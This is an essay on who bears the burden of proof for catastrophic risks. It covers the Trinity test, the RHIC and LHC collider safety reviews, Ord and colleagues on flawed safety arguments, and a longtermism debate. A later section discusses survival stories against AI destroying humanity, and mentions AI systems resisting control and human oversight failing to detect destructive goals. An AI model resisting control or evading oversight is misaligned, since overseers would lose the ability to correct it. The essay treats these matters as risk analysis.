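In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. Bethe, whom he consulted through an intermediary, thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the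 limit as one in three million, a ninth as large, so one of the two versions must be a mistake.

The physical argument was much better than the number, but the number shows what risk Compton thought acceptable. The world then had a little over two billion people, so three chances in a million of killing everyone meant an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. Nobody outside the project could object, since the project was secret. The physicists themselves demanded the proof and decided whether they had met that demand. They were also under time pressure, and the default was to continue. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer feared a German bomb and decided to press ahead while they tried to quantify the risk.

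### Collider safety reviews

In 1999 the demand came from the public. Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together, and people worried that it might create a black hole. As Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case (2009)*, the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but mentioned that the machine might instead produce strangelets, hypothetical small lumps of "strange matter" that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but reporters began to call, and a committee of four physicists, including Wilczek, reviewed the danger.

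In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave two arguments for safety, one of them theoretical. A strangelet disaster could happen only if strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, the collider can make such lumps, and the lumps have a negative charge, so that they attract ordinary nuclei. The committee thought each condition unlikely, especially the last two.

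The other argument was that similar collisions had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei. Iron nuclei from cosmic rays have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon. For a bubble of lower-energy space, the committee cited an estimate of 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ planned at RHIC. But if one of those 10⁴⁷ collisions had started a bubble, nobody would have survived to observe it, so our survival alone could not show that such collisions were safe. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to solve this problem in 2005, five years after RHIC started running.

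The argument from the Moon also has exceptions. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would usually be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, while one made in a collider could be nearly at rest. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that sufficiently unlikely assumptions could make the Moon's survival irrelevant, and wrote, "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". This is a reasonable complaint about critics who only say that something unknown might happen. But the exceptions here were specific, so by Rescher's rules the committee had to answer them. It replied that the theoretical arguments were enough without the Moon.

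The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was black holes. Most physicists assumed that any black hole it made would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. Then two physicists proposed using the collider to test the theory of Hawking radiation, and critics asked how a theory that still needed testing could guarantee safety.

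Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. The first was that several physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay. The second was that black holes that did not decay should also keep their electric charge. Matter slows charged black holes, so the Earth would already have stopped many made by cosmic rays, and it has come to no harm. The third was that stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to harm the Earth within its natural lifetime, or grow so fast that similar ones would already have destroyed the very old white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers observe.

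Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever", but they did not publish a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

### How small a risk would have to be

Kent complained that nobody had decided before the RHIC reviews what would count as safe. Arnon Dar and two colleagues had used the observed rate of exploding stars to show that the chance of a strangelet disaster in ten years of running was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, and they called this limit "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world's six billion people and got an expected loss of up to 120 lives. He argued that no government would have allowed RHIC to run if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the committee's own review said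 that a limit of about one in 10,000, which by the same arithmetic allows an expected 600,000 deaths, left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee removed the comment and declined to say what limit would be acceptable.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Kent stresses that if current theory is correct, the true risk is zero. He argues that someone who relies on a limit alone should be willing to proceed even if the true risk were that high.

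He also found that the Moon's survival was weaker evidence than it looked. At the strangelet production rate corresponding to the committee's limits, cosmic rays would be expected to have made one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far, and the Moon would have had about a 37 percent chance of surviving by luck. Someone who initially gave a 10 percent probability to strangelets forming at that rate, and 90 percent to their never forming, would still give the first possibility almost 4 percent after accounting for the Moon's survival.

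Kent based his threshold on British rules for nuclear waste, which treat a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people as unacceptable. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive, the same expected number of deaths gives a yearly limit of about 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a thousand trillion. If the lives of future generations count too, and humanity could otherwise last another billion years, his limit falls to about 10⁻²². Tegmark and Bostrom's figure of one in a trillion is 1,000 times higher than even the first limit.

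Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. Others proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, at most about one in 100 million a year. Kent answers that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out how many die naturally. That is a good answer to the asteroid test, but it doesn't show that 10⁻¹⁵ is the right limit, since the waste rules may be stricter than people would want for research with large benefits. Kent concedes that a comparison of costs and benefits might justify a looser limit, but says that Brookhaven should then have argued that the risk was worth taking, instead of arguing that it was negligible.

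The choice of judges also mattered. The committee found no reason to delay the start of RHIC, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk (2016)* notes that a delay could have benefited CERN, Brookhaven's rival. This is a reason to want other people to check the physics, though it doesn't make the physics wrong.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

All these limits assume that the reasoning behind them is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, what it really gives is the risk *if its argument is sound*. To get the overall risk, one has to average this with the risk if the argument is flawed, weighting each by its probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

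P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the risk given a flaw is one in ten thousand. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000000101

The overall risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure of one in a billion. About 99 percent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The total would still be about one in ten million if the stated risk were zero or Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰. With the world population then at 6.5 billion, the expected number of deaths is about 650, compared with 6.5 under the stated risk.

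A flaw could also mean that the report overestimated the risk, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by far more. If a report put the risk at 10 percent, correcting for a possible flaw would hardly matter.

Errors in science and medicine help show whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. In physics, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its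 crew.

The study by Dar and his colleagues needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately for errors in the underlying theory, the model built from it and the calculations. An independent recalculation would catch an arithmetic error, but it would probably repeat a mistake like the Castle Bravo designers' if it used the same model.

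These error rates probably overstate the problem somewhat, because many flaws do not change a paper's conclusion. For example, Dar and his colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their limit allows about a 63 percent chance that the collider would destroy the Earth in that time. The mistake was embarrassing, but it did not affect the limit itself.

The risk given a flaw is harder to estimate. Someone who learns that a safety argument has failed has lost a reason for thinking the experiment safe, but hasn't learned that it is dangerous, so their credence in its safety should return to roughly what it was without the argument. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that credence would be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw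 would have to be below about 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without an argument. A physicist who considers strangelets and stable black holes far-fetched would readily assume it, and the formula can't settle that disagreement.

### Whether anyone could meet this burden

If every safety argument might be flawed, nobody can show that anything is safe when the standard of proof is certainty.

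A lower standard can be met because a second argument can cover the case in which the first fails. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe when both fail is still one in ten thousand, the possibility of flawed arguments adds one in ten billion to the overall risk, rather than one in ten million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for combining three arguments in this way.

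Arguments are rarely fully independent, though. Kent points out that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments about strangelets share some assumptions, so one surprise in physics could undermine both. A one in 100,000 chance of a shared mistake would add one in a billion to the risk, ten times as much as two independent flaws. Kent's own limit would be much harder to meet. On these figures, getting below 10⁻¹⁵ a year over ten years of running would take four fully independent arguments, and physicists probably could not find four arguments about the same collision that share no assumptions. Whether the burden of proof is impossible to meet therefore depends mostly on the threshold.

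Kent considers the complaint that such limits are "impossibly Utopian" and would halt science, and replies that nobody had tried hard enough to know. Brookhaven could have paid for more theoretical work and then run cautious preliminary experiments to test the relevant physics before running the collider at full energy. He accepts that people would have to reconsider a limit that still proved unworkable. His reply is persuasive about RHIC, where a delay would have taken up some physicists' time and money, but it would be less so if the delay itself killed people, as it might in a famine.

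A more general objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can strictly prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. This reply depends on the absence of a mechanism, so it doesn't apply to RHIC. Physicists had described how strangelets might consume the Earth, but nobody had described how leaving the machine switched off would do so. A critic therefore has to describe how a technology could cause a catastrophe to give anyone a reason to treat it differently from the pencil. That description makes it reasonable to ask for a safety argument and to check it for flaws.

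Ord and colleagues admit that their argument may itself be flawed. In their example, they revise a report's risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that this revision was wrong, the weighted average of the two estimates would still be about one in ten million.

They recommend that independent groups repeat the calculations, and that one team argue for safety while another tries to demonstrate a danger. Kent had proposed much the same in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, where he took the second team's side. He observed that in everyday research, scientists sensibly ignore an idea with a 1 percent chance of being right because they have better things to work on. Someone trying to rule out a global catastrophe has to break that habit, which may be difficult for people who badly want the experiment to go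 ahead. For the bacterium, the regulator could pay a few sceptical ecologists to design the greenhouse trial in which the strain is most likely to survive.

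## The dispute over whether catastrophe claims start with low credence

Bayes' rule requires a prior, and with a speculative risk the choice of prior may matter more than any later evidence. In December 2025 the philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell argued about what prior to assign to large claims about humanity's future, and who has to defend it. Thorstad thinks such claims start with a negligible credence, while Chappell thinks a negligible credence needs defending too.

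Both were writing about longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important things people can do now. Longtermists often prioritize reducing existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future development.

### Thorstad's case for a negligible default

The dispute goes back to *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022). Thorstad pointed out that a high existential risk can make work on reducing it less valuable, though people often defend that work by saying the risk is high. Suppose humanity has a 20 percent chance of dying out in every century. On average it would then complete four more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the average only to five, because later centuries would be as dangerous as before. So for the work to have astronomical value, the danger has to fall to a very low level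 soon and stay there. The claim that it will is called the time of perils hypothesis, and Thorstad argued that it is probably false.

Thorstad takes a more general position in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). In his view, the time of perils hypothesis is implausible before anyone looks at the evidence, and nobody has offered enough evidence to change that. He says the same of the claim that AI or engineered diseases pose a large existential risk in the near future. He complains that longtermists often contest neither point and instead reply that even a small probability of such high stakes is enough, a reply he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. One of his examples comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who argues that if there is a 0.01 percent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and lowering the risk of extinction by one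 part in 10²⁰ would be worth 10²⁸ lives. Thorstad objects that the blogger gives no substantial evidence for probabilities like this one.

Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because God might reward them infinitely, and critics answered that some other god might punish them infinitely for the same belief. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He sees no point in answering it with a rival scenario full of Christmas cheer. People could keep inventing such scenarios endlessly, so they have to argue about how plausible each one is.

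He adds that most such scenarios must be very improbable, because incompatible scenarios cannot all be likely. At most 100 of them can have a probability of 1 percent each, and people can describe far more than 100. Thorstad concludes that strong claims about the distant future have a trivial probability by default, and that anyone who assigns a higher one must argue for it. The time of perils hypothesis is such a claim. In the versions that support the highest values, the risk is perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or longer. Thorstad does not find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1 percent, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

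Each use of the gambit also shrinks the expected benefit. Suppose a longtermist relies on a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall, a 1 percent chance that the population will then grow enormously, and a 1 percent chance that morality requires people to pursue tiny chances of huge benefits. Together, these divide the expected benefit by a million. A dozen such appeals would divide it by 10²⁴ and reduce Bentham's Bulldog's 10²⁸ lives to 10,000. Even eight would bring the probability down to 10⁻¹⁶, below the lowest cut-off Thorstad cites for ignoring small probabilities altogether (5 × 10⁻¹⁶).

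This arithmetic assumes that the uncertain claims must all be true. If any one of them would be enough, each extra claim raises the overall probability. Thorstad is probably right about the time of perils hypothesis, whose parts all have to hold, but a longtermist may also have several separate reasons for thinking the stakes are high.

### Chappell's reply

Thorstad was partly answering *Rule high stakes in, not out* (Chappell, 2025). Chappell starts from Ord and colleagues' point that the chance that an argument is flawed can be much larger than the tiny risk it estimates. Suppose someone has 99 percent credence in a model on which a project would save 1,000 lives, and 1 percent credence in a model on which it would save 10 billion. Using only the more probable model, they would expect the project to save 1,000 lives, but weighting both models by credence gives about 100 million, nearly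 all of it from the model that is probably wrong.

Chappell later called this mistake the best model fallacy. He thought Thorstad had made it in 2022 by moving from "the time of perils hypothesis is probably false" to doubts about the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell says that to rule out high stakes, a critic must show that the scenario most favourable to longtermism is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so".

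He does not think every scenario deserves a credence of 1 percent. He makes an exception when another possibility has the opposite stakes and cancels the first, as with the rival gods. He also accepts that people may give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it warranted, and he answers Pascal's mugger this way. But he finds the time of perils hypothesis far more credible than a mugger's threat.

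Chappell gives his reasons in an earlier post, *X-risk agnosticism*. Humanity might spread so widely through space that no single disaster could reach everyone, or safe AI might become much better at preventing disasters than anyone is at causing them. He calls both possibilities speculative. He is also unsure how to estimate existential risk. History is reassuring, since humanity has never wiped itself out, but many AI experts are worried, and earlier human species fared badly against more intelligent competitors. Chappell spreads his credence over these approaches and considers any estimate from 0.1 to 5 percent reasonable for this century. His own guess is about 1 percent.

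He admits that these are "basically made-up numbers". Still, spreading credence this way makes it hard to arrive at a very low estimate. Someone who wants an overall risk below 0.01 percent has to give the approaches that put the risk at 10 percent a combined weight of less than 0.1 percent. Thorstad could reply that some approaches deserve that little weight, but he would then have to explain why.

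In a comment on Thorstad's post, Chappell similarly argues that reasonable people disagree about what is implausible before the evidence comes in. He takes Thorstad to assume that humanity could not settle other star systems within the next two thousand years, which he finds very implausible. Chappell says it is "just stacking the deck" if Thorstad treats his own priors as justified and his opponents' as unjustified until they supply "extensive argument". On Chappell's view, anyone may report a disagreement, but whoever tries to change the other person's mind, whether Thorstad or a longtermist, takes on a dialectical burden to offer a reason.

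### How the exchange developed

David Mathers, one of several readers who joined in over the next few days, thought the time of carols was a poor comparison because it is much more specific than the time of perils and nobody has argued for it. More importantly, people generally want to survive and so will probably try to lower the risk and keep it low, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. This seems right, and Thorstad's arithmetic doesn't rule it out, since it proves that most scenarios must be improbable but not which ones. Mathers still found the probability very hard to assess. He suspected he would side with Chappell if Thorstad's "very low" meant less than about 1 in 10,000.

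A reader called David T pointed out that Chappell had dismissed the time of carols without giving it a probability or arguing against it. So Chappell also treats some claims as negligible by default. He and Thorstad disagree about which claims belong in that group, and they can't settle that with a general rule about the burden of proof.

Another reader, TFD, objected that one credible high-stakes model is not enough, because an expected value is a sum over every possibility. The other terms may add up to a large negative number even if none of them mirrors the positive one. If the project in the example above also has a 5 percent chance of backfiring, with two billion lives lost, the expected loss of 100 million lives cancels the gain. Chappell answered that nobody can model every possibility and that people need rules of thumb. His rule is still useful as a warning against relying on a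 single model, but it doesn't show that the total is high.

Thorstad defended calling the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive" in his papers without giving a probability of his own. He said academic readers would rightly object to a figure such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that the paper had not supported. Chappell replied that he wanted the paper to make clear that the important question is whether the probability is negligible, and that he had not asked for Thorstad's personal credence.

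Chappell has the better argument on this point. "Inconclusive" could describe a hypothesis with a probability of 10 percent or 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the difference matters greatly to anyone deciding what to do. Thorstad's own standard for academic papers requires support for a negligible figure as much as for a substantial one. But this doesn't support Chappell's 1 percent either. He said the numbers in his post were illustrations, enough only for readers who roughly shared his priors. Each therefore has an attitudinal burden for his own credence, and neither can meet it by showing that the other hasn't met his.

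In January 2026 the discussion turned to AI. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argued that humanity will sooner or later build artificial superintelligence, that there is at least a 1 percent chance of this within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concluded that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions, and asked those who disagreed which premise they rejected. (Not being confident of survival is compatible with thinking it likely. If superintelligence had a 1 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity if it did, the risk would be 0.1 percent.)

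Vasco Grilo replied that he put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million and knew of no quantitative empirical modelling that suggested otherwise. He called his own figure a guess and cited no modelling for it. If no one has a good model, asking for one favours whatever number the person asking already believes.

### Asking sceptics how humanity survives

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the burden of proof more fully. They begin with a two-premise argument for catastrophe: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, so they ask sceptics which of four survival stories they rely on.

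- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research.
- In alignment, AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- In oversight, people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

People tend to call stories of AI catastrophe speculative. Cappelen and colleagues answer that stories of survival may be just as speculative, and they raise difficulties for each one. AI has been improving quickly, with a great deal of talent and money behind it. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country and company has a reason to keep developing AI. Humans and AI systems may compete for resources, and the systems may resist control. Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful.

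To estimate the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply together the probabilities that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. "Destruction" here includes near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy, and the period is a few thousand years, so the results are not comparable with Chappell's figures for this century. They work through several imaginary people's estimates of how likely each story is to succeed:

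| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between a 5 and a 25 percent chance, and they put the resulting risk at roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32 percent. A more misleading error is their claim that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That number is the ratio between the pessimist's and the optimist's probabilities of destruction. The optimist's probability of survival is 99.99 percent and the pessimist's is 34 percent, a difference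 of a factor of about three.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5 percent. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight together need at least a 75 percent chance of doing so to keep the risk below 5 percent. They consider 75 percent a strong view for an optimist, but it may not seem strong to engineers who expect most safety problems to get solved. Someone who said 90 percent would arrive at a risk of 2 percent. The strong optimist's position is much harder to defend, because it requires a 90 percent chance that oversight would work after the other three protections had failed.

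It is fair to demand a survival story from someone who says that humanity *will* survive, but not from someone who says only that the argument for catastrophe is weak. A company that builds more powerful AI is relying on some survival story even if it hasn't stated one, so it is fair to ask the company which one.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. There might be many superhuman AI systems, with the safe ones restraining the dangerous ones. Any missing story is another chance of survival, so the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter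 who cancels. In practice, they say, such a list covers nearly everything. The comparison seems too generous to their method, because people know from experience why friends miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside extremely powerful AI.

### Risks that build up gradually

Another critic, Kate Vredenburgh, welcomes the shifted burden because it makes optimists say how institutions, as well as AI systems, would have to change. But she thinks the model suits only some risks. Drawing on work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she distinguishes decisive risks, such as nuclear war, from accumulative ones, which resemble financial crises. No single bank causes such a crisis. Banks reduce their cash reserves over many years without trouble, until a shock that the system could once have absorbed brings it down.

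AI could weaken societies in a similar way, as governments, armies and businesses come to depend on many interconnected systems. None of the systems would have to be especially powerful, so a technical plateau might not prevent this. A ban would also be less likely. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is one of the more plausible things that could lead to a ban, but a system that is slowly becoming fragile may not have a serious accident until it is too late. Vredenburgh therefore recommends regular tests of how well the whole system would withstand a shock, like the stress tests that central banks began to rely on after the financial crisis.

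Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model already allows for gradual risks because it covers a long period. If fairly weak AI systems led to human extinction over several hundred years, that would not count as a technical plateau, since the systems would have been powerful enough to cause extinction.

This reply saves the model, but it makes a technical plateau harder to achieve, because scientific barriers have to stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity slowly as well as suddenly. Someone who gave every story a 40 percent chance of success would put the risk at about 13 percent. If Vredenburgh's argument persuaded that person to lower the figure for a technical plateau to 20 percent, the risk would rise to about 17 percent. The estimates for a ban might have to come down too.

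### How the framing changes the default

One can also estimate the risk by listing the premises that all have to be true for a catastrophe to happen. Suppose there are six, and someone gives each a 60 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. The result is about 5 percent:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.047

Now suppose the same person considers four routes to survival instead, and gives each a 60 percent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The result is about 13 percent:

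0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.130

The person has learned nothing new about AI, and the second answer is higher only because it multiplies fewer numbers. With the two premises of Cappelen and colleagues' argument at 60 percent each, the answer would be 36 percent. Someone who splits a 60 percent premise into two equally probable parts should give each part about 77 percent to keep the product the same. But a person with no firm view about the parts may well give each one 60 percent, and then the result depends largely on the number of parts.

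The choice of framing matters much more if one side has to prove every item on its list. A strict judge might give a 10 percent chance to any claim that nobody has established. Applying this rule to the six premises gives a one in a million risk of catastrophe, while applying it to the four survival stories gives the pessimist's 66 percent. The judge is equally ignorant and equally strict in both cases, but missing evidence counts against catastrophe in the first and against survival in the second.

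Neither list is complete. Six premises normally describe one path to catastrophe, so any other path makes the true risk higher. Four survival stories leave out other ways to survive, so the true risk may be lower. If a fifth story also had a 60 percent chance of failing, the estimated risk would fall from 13 percent to about 8 percent. Dung therefore suggests taking an upper bound from the survival method and a lower bound from a more direct method. In this example, the risk would lie between 5 and 13 percent if the 60 percent figures were right.

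Estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises might not be right even on average, because uncertainty about one premise often carries over to the next. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that six premises each have a 40 percent chance of being true or that each has an 80 percent chance. The average for each premise is 60 percent, and multiplying six of those gives about 4.7 percent. But six premises at 80 percent give 26 percent, six at 40 percent give 0.4 percent, and the average of those two results is about 13 percent, nearly three times as high.

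Reframing can also make an opponent look overconfident, sometimes unfairly. A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* compared one person who gives the time of perils hypothesis a 10 percent chance with another who gives it 10⁻²⁰. The second sounds absurdly sure. But if both are asked how likely humanity is to die out in the 50th century, given that it survives until then, the second can say one in a thousand, while the first, who thinks the danger may well have passed, seems to need a vanishingly small number. The commenter later retracted this argument. The expected future can be enormous even if nobody claims that any century is almost perfectly safe. If the risk in the Nth century is about 1/N, the chance of surviving N centuries also falls roughly as 1/N, so the chance of dying out in the Nth century falls as 1/N². Multiplying that by a value proportional to N gives terms of about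 1/N, whose sum grows without limit.

People who want to know the risk can estimate it under both framings and revise their numbers until the two answers agree. The critic of the engineered bacterium could estimate the probability of each of the five steps to worldwide crop loss, and then the chances that the missing nutrient, competition from native microbes and quarantine would each fail to prevent it. If the second answer were ten times the first, the critic would know without running a trial that one of the lists contained a mistake.

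### What makes a claim extraordinary

Sceptics often justify starting with low credence by the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In the comments on Chappell's 2026 post, an AI researcher who writes as fergusq used it against the claim that superintelligence might arrive within a decade, and added that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim.

Read as a statement about belief, the maxim follows from Bayes' rule. To raise a credence from one in a million to 50 percent, the evidence has to be about a million times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Reaching 1 percent takes a ratio of only about 10,000, or about 10 if the prior is one in a thousand. So under the maxim, someone who says that AI *will* destroy humanity needs much stronger evidence than someone who says there is a 1 percent chance that it will.

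Bayes' rule doesn't determine which claims are extraordinary. fergusq considered all the decades in which superintelligence might arrive and put the chance for any particular one far below 1 percent. Chappell replied that the current decade is not typical, because AI has already made surprising progress and a fair number of experts take superintelligence seriously. fergusq answered that early progress can be misleading. For example, Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine in 1843, and the first general-purpose digital computer did not appear until 1945. Chappell thought that people in 1843 should still have considered rapid progress more likely in their own time than in an average decade, even if they were 99 percent sure that it would soon stall.

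Chappell's comparison is more informative because it uses more of what people know about the present. fergusq also held that AI technology at the time was not on the way to superintelligence. AI systems have become much more capable since that exchange, which makes a figure far below 1 percent harder to defend.

Mathers argued instead that supernatural claims are extraordinary because they conflict with well-confirmed science, whereas advanced AI is possible in principle and some of the world's largest companies are trying to build it. Mathers guessed that it had a 25 percent chance of arriving within 100 years, but thought this might be much too high. Spread evenly, that chance would be 2.5 percent per decade, and cutting it to a fifth for the coming decade would leave 0.5 percent.

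By this test, a worldwide catastrophe from AI is not extraordinary in the way that telepathy is. It is unprecedented, but so was every new technology, and what counts as a precedent depends on the comparison. No machine on record has destroyed humanity, but there are recorded cases of intelligent species losing out to more intelligent competitors. Rescher's presumption for the usual course of things has the same problem, since what counts as usual also depends on the comparison. A very detailed story still deserves a lower prior than a vague one, because it has more ways to be false.

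fergusq suspected AI companies of exaggerating, because they might lose investors if they said that superintelligence was far away. If they would predict its early arrival whatever they believed, their predictions are no evidence at all. Mathers thought that they still deserved some weight, because investors were risking large sums on rapid progress and worried researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were not simply repeating company advertising. fergusq replied that investors often understand the technology poorly and that the two researchers should show their evidence.

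Waiting may not settle the dispute. Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, noted that if a decade passes without superintelligence, someone who gave it a 2 percent chance can still claim to have been right, as can someone who gave it 0.002 percent. By Bayes' rule, the uneventful decade favours the second person by a factor of only about 1.02. Evidence about how AI systems work and how quickly they improve could distinguish between the two estimates much sooner. The same applies to Grilo's estimate of one in ten million. Ruling out nearly every way of being wrong about a technology nobody has built yet, as someone that confident has done, is also a remarkable claim.

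## How the costs of error set the burden for action

Once the regulator has a credence that the bacterium is dangerous, it still has to decide what credence is too high. For Tim's ladder, the threshold depended on how bad each mistake would be. Philosophers of science have asked whether the same is true when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. They call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

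### Whether scientists can leave the costs to others

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing the consequences of error. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians make this kind of choice when they pick a significance level. At the common 5 percent level, a test gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real effect. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

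Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required before they tested the bomb, and whether they had consciously asked the question. Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million, published six years later, is at least a partial answer.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let the people who will act on those probabilities weigh the consequences of error. If a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, the probability that the whole batch is safe might be high enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but not a child. A scientist who accepted or rejected the hypothesis that the batch is safe would mislead either the vet or the doctor. Similarly, a 2 percent chance that the bacterium will spread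 might be acceptable for a small plot that the laboratory can sterilise afterwards, but not for general sale.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 percent also accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 2 percent. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view bears little resemblance to ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

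In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by assuming something more general about how they report. For example, if the regulator's form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", an adviser has to decide which word fits a 2 percent risk, and the regulator may treat "low" as permission. Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good aim, but the regulator then needs a way to weigh the costs of error.

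### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the regulator's credence that the bacterium is dangerous. Let *L* be the loss from permitting it if it is dangerous, and *C* the loss from restricting it if it is safe, each measured against what the right decision would have achieved. Permitting the bacterium then has an expected loss of *pL*, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Restricting it is better when:

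pL > (1 − p)C

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, or:

p > C / (C + L)

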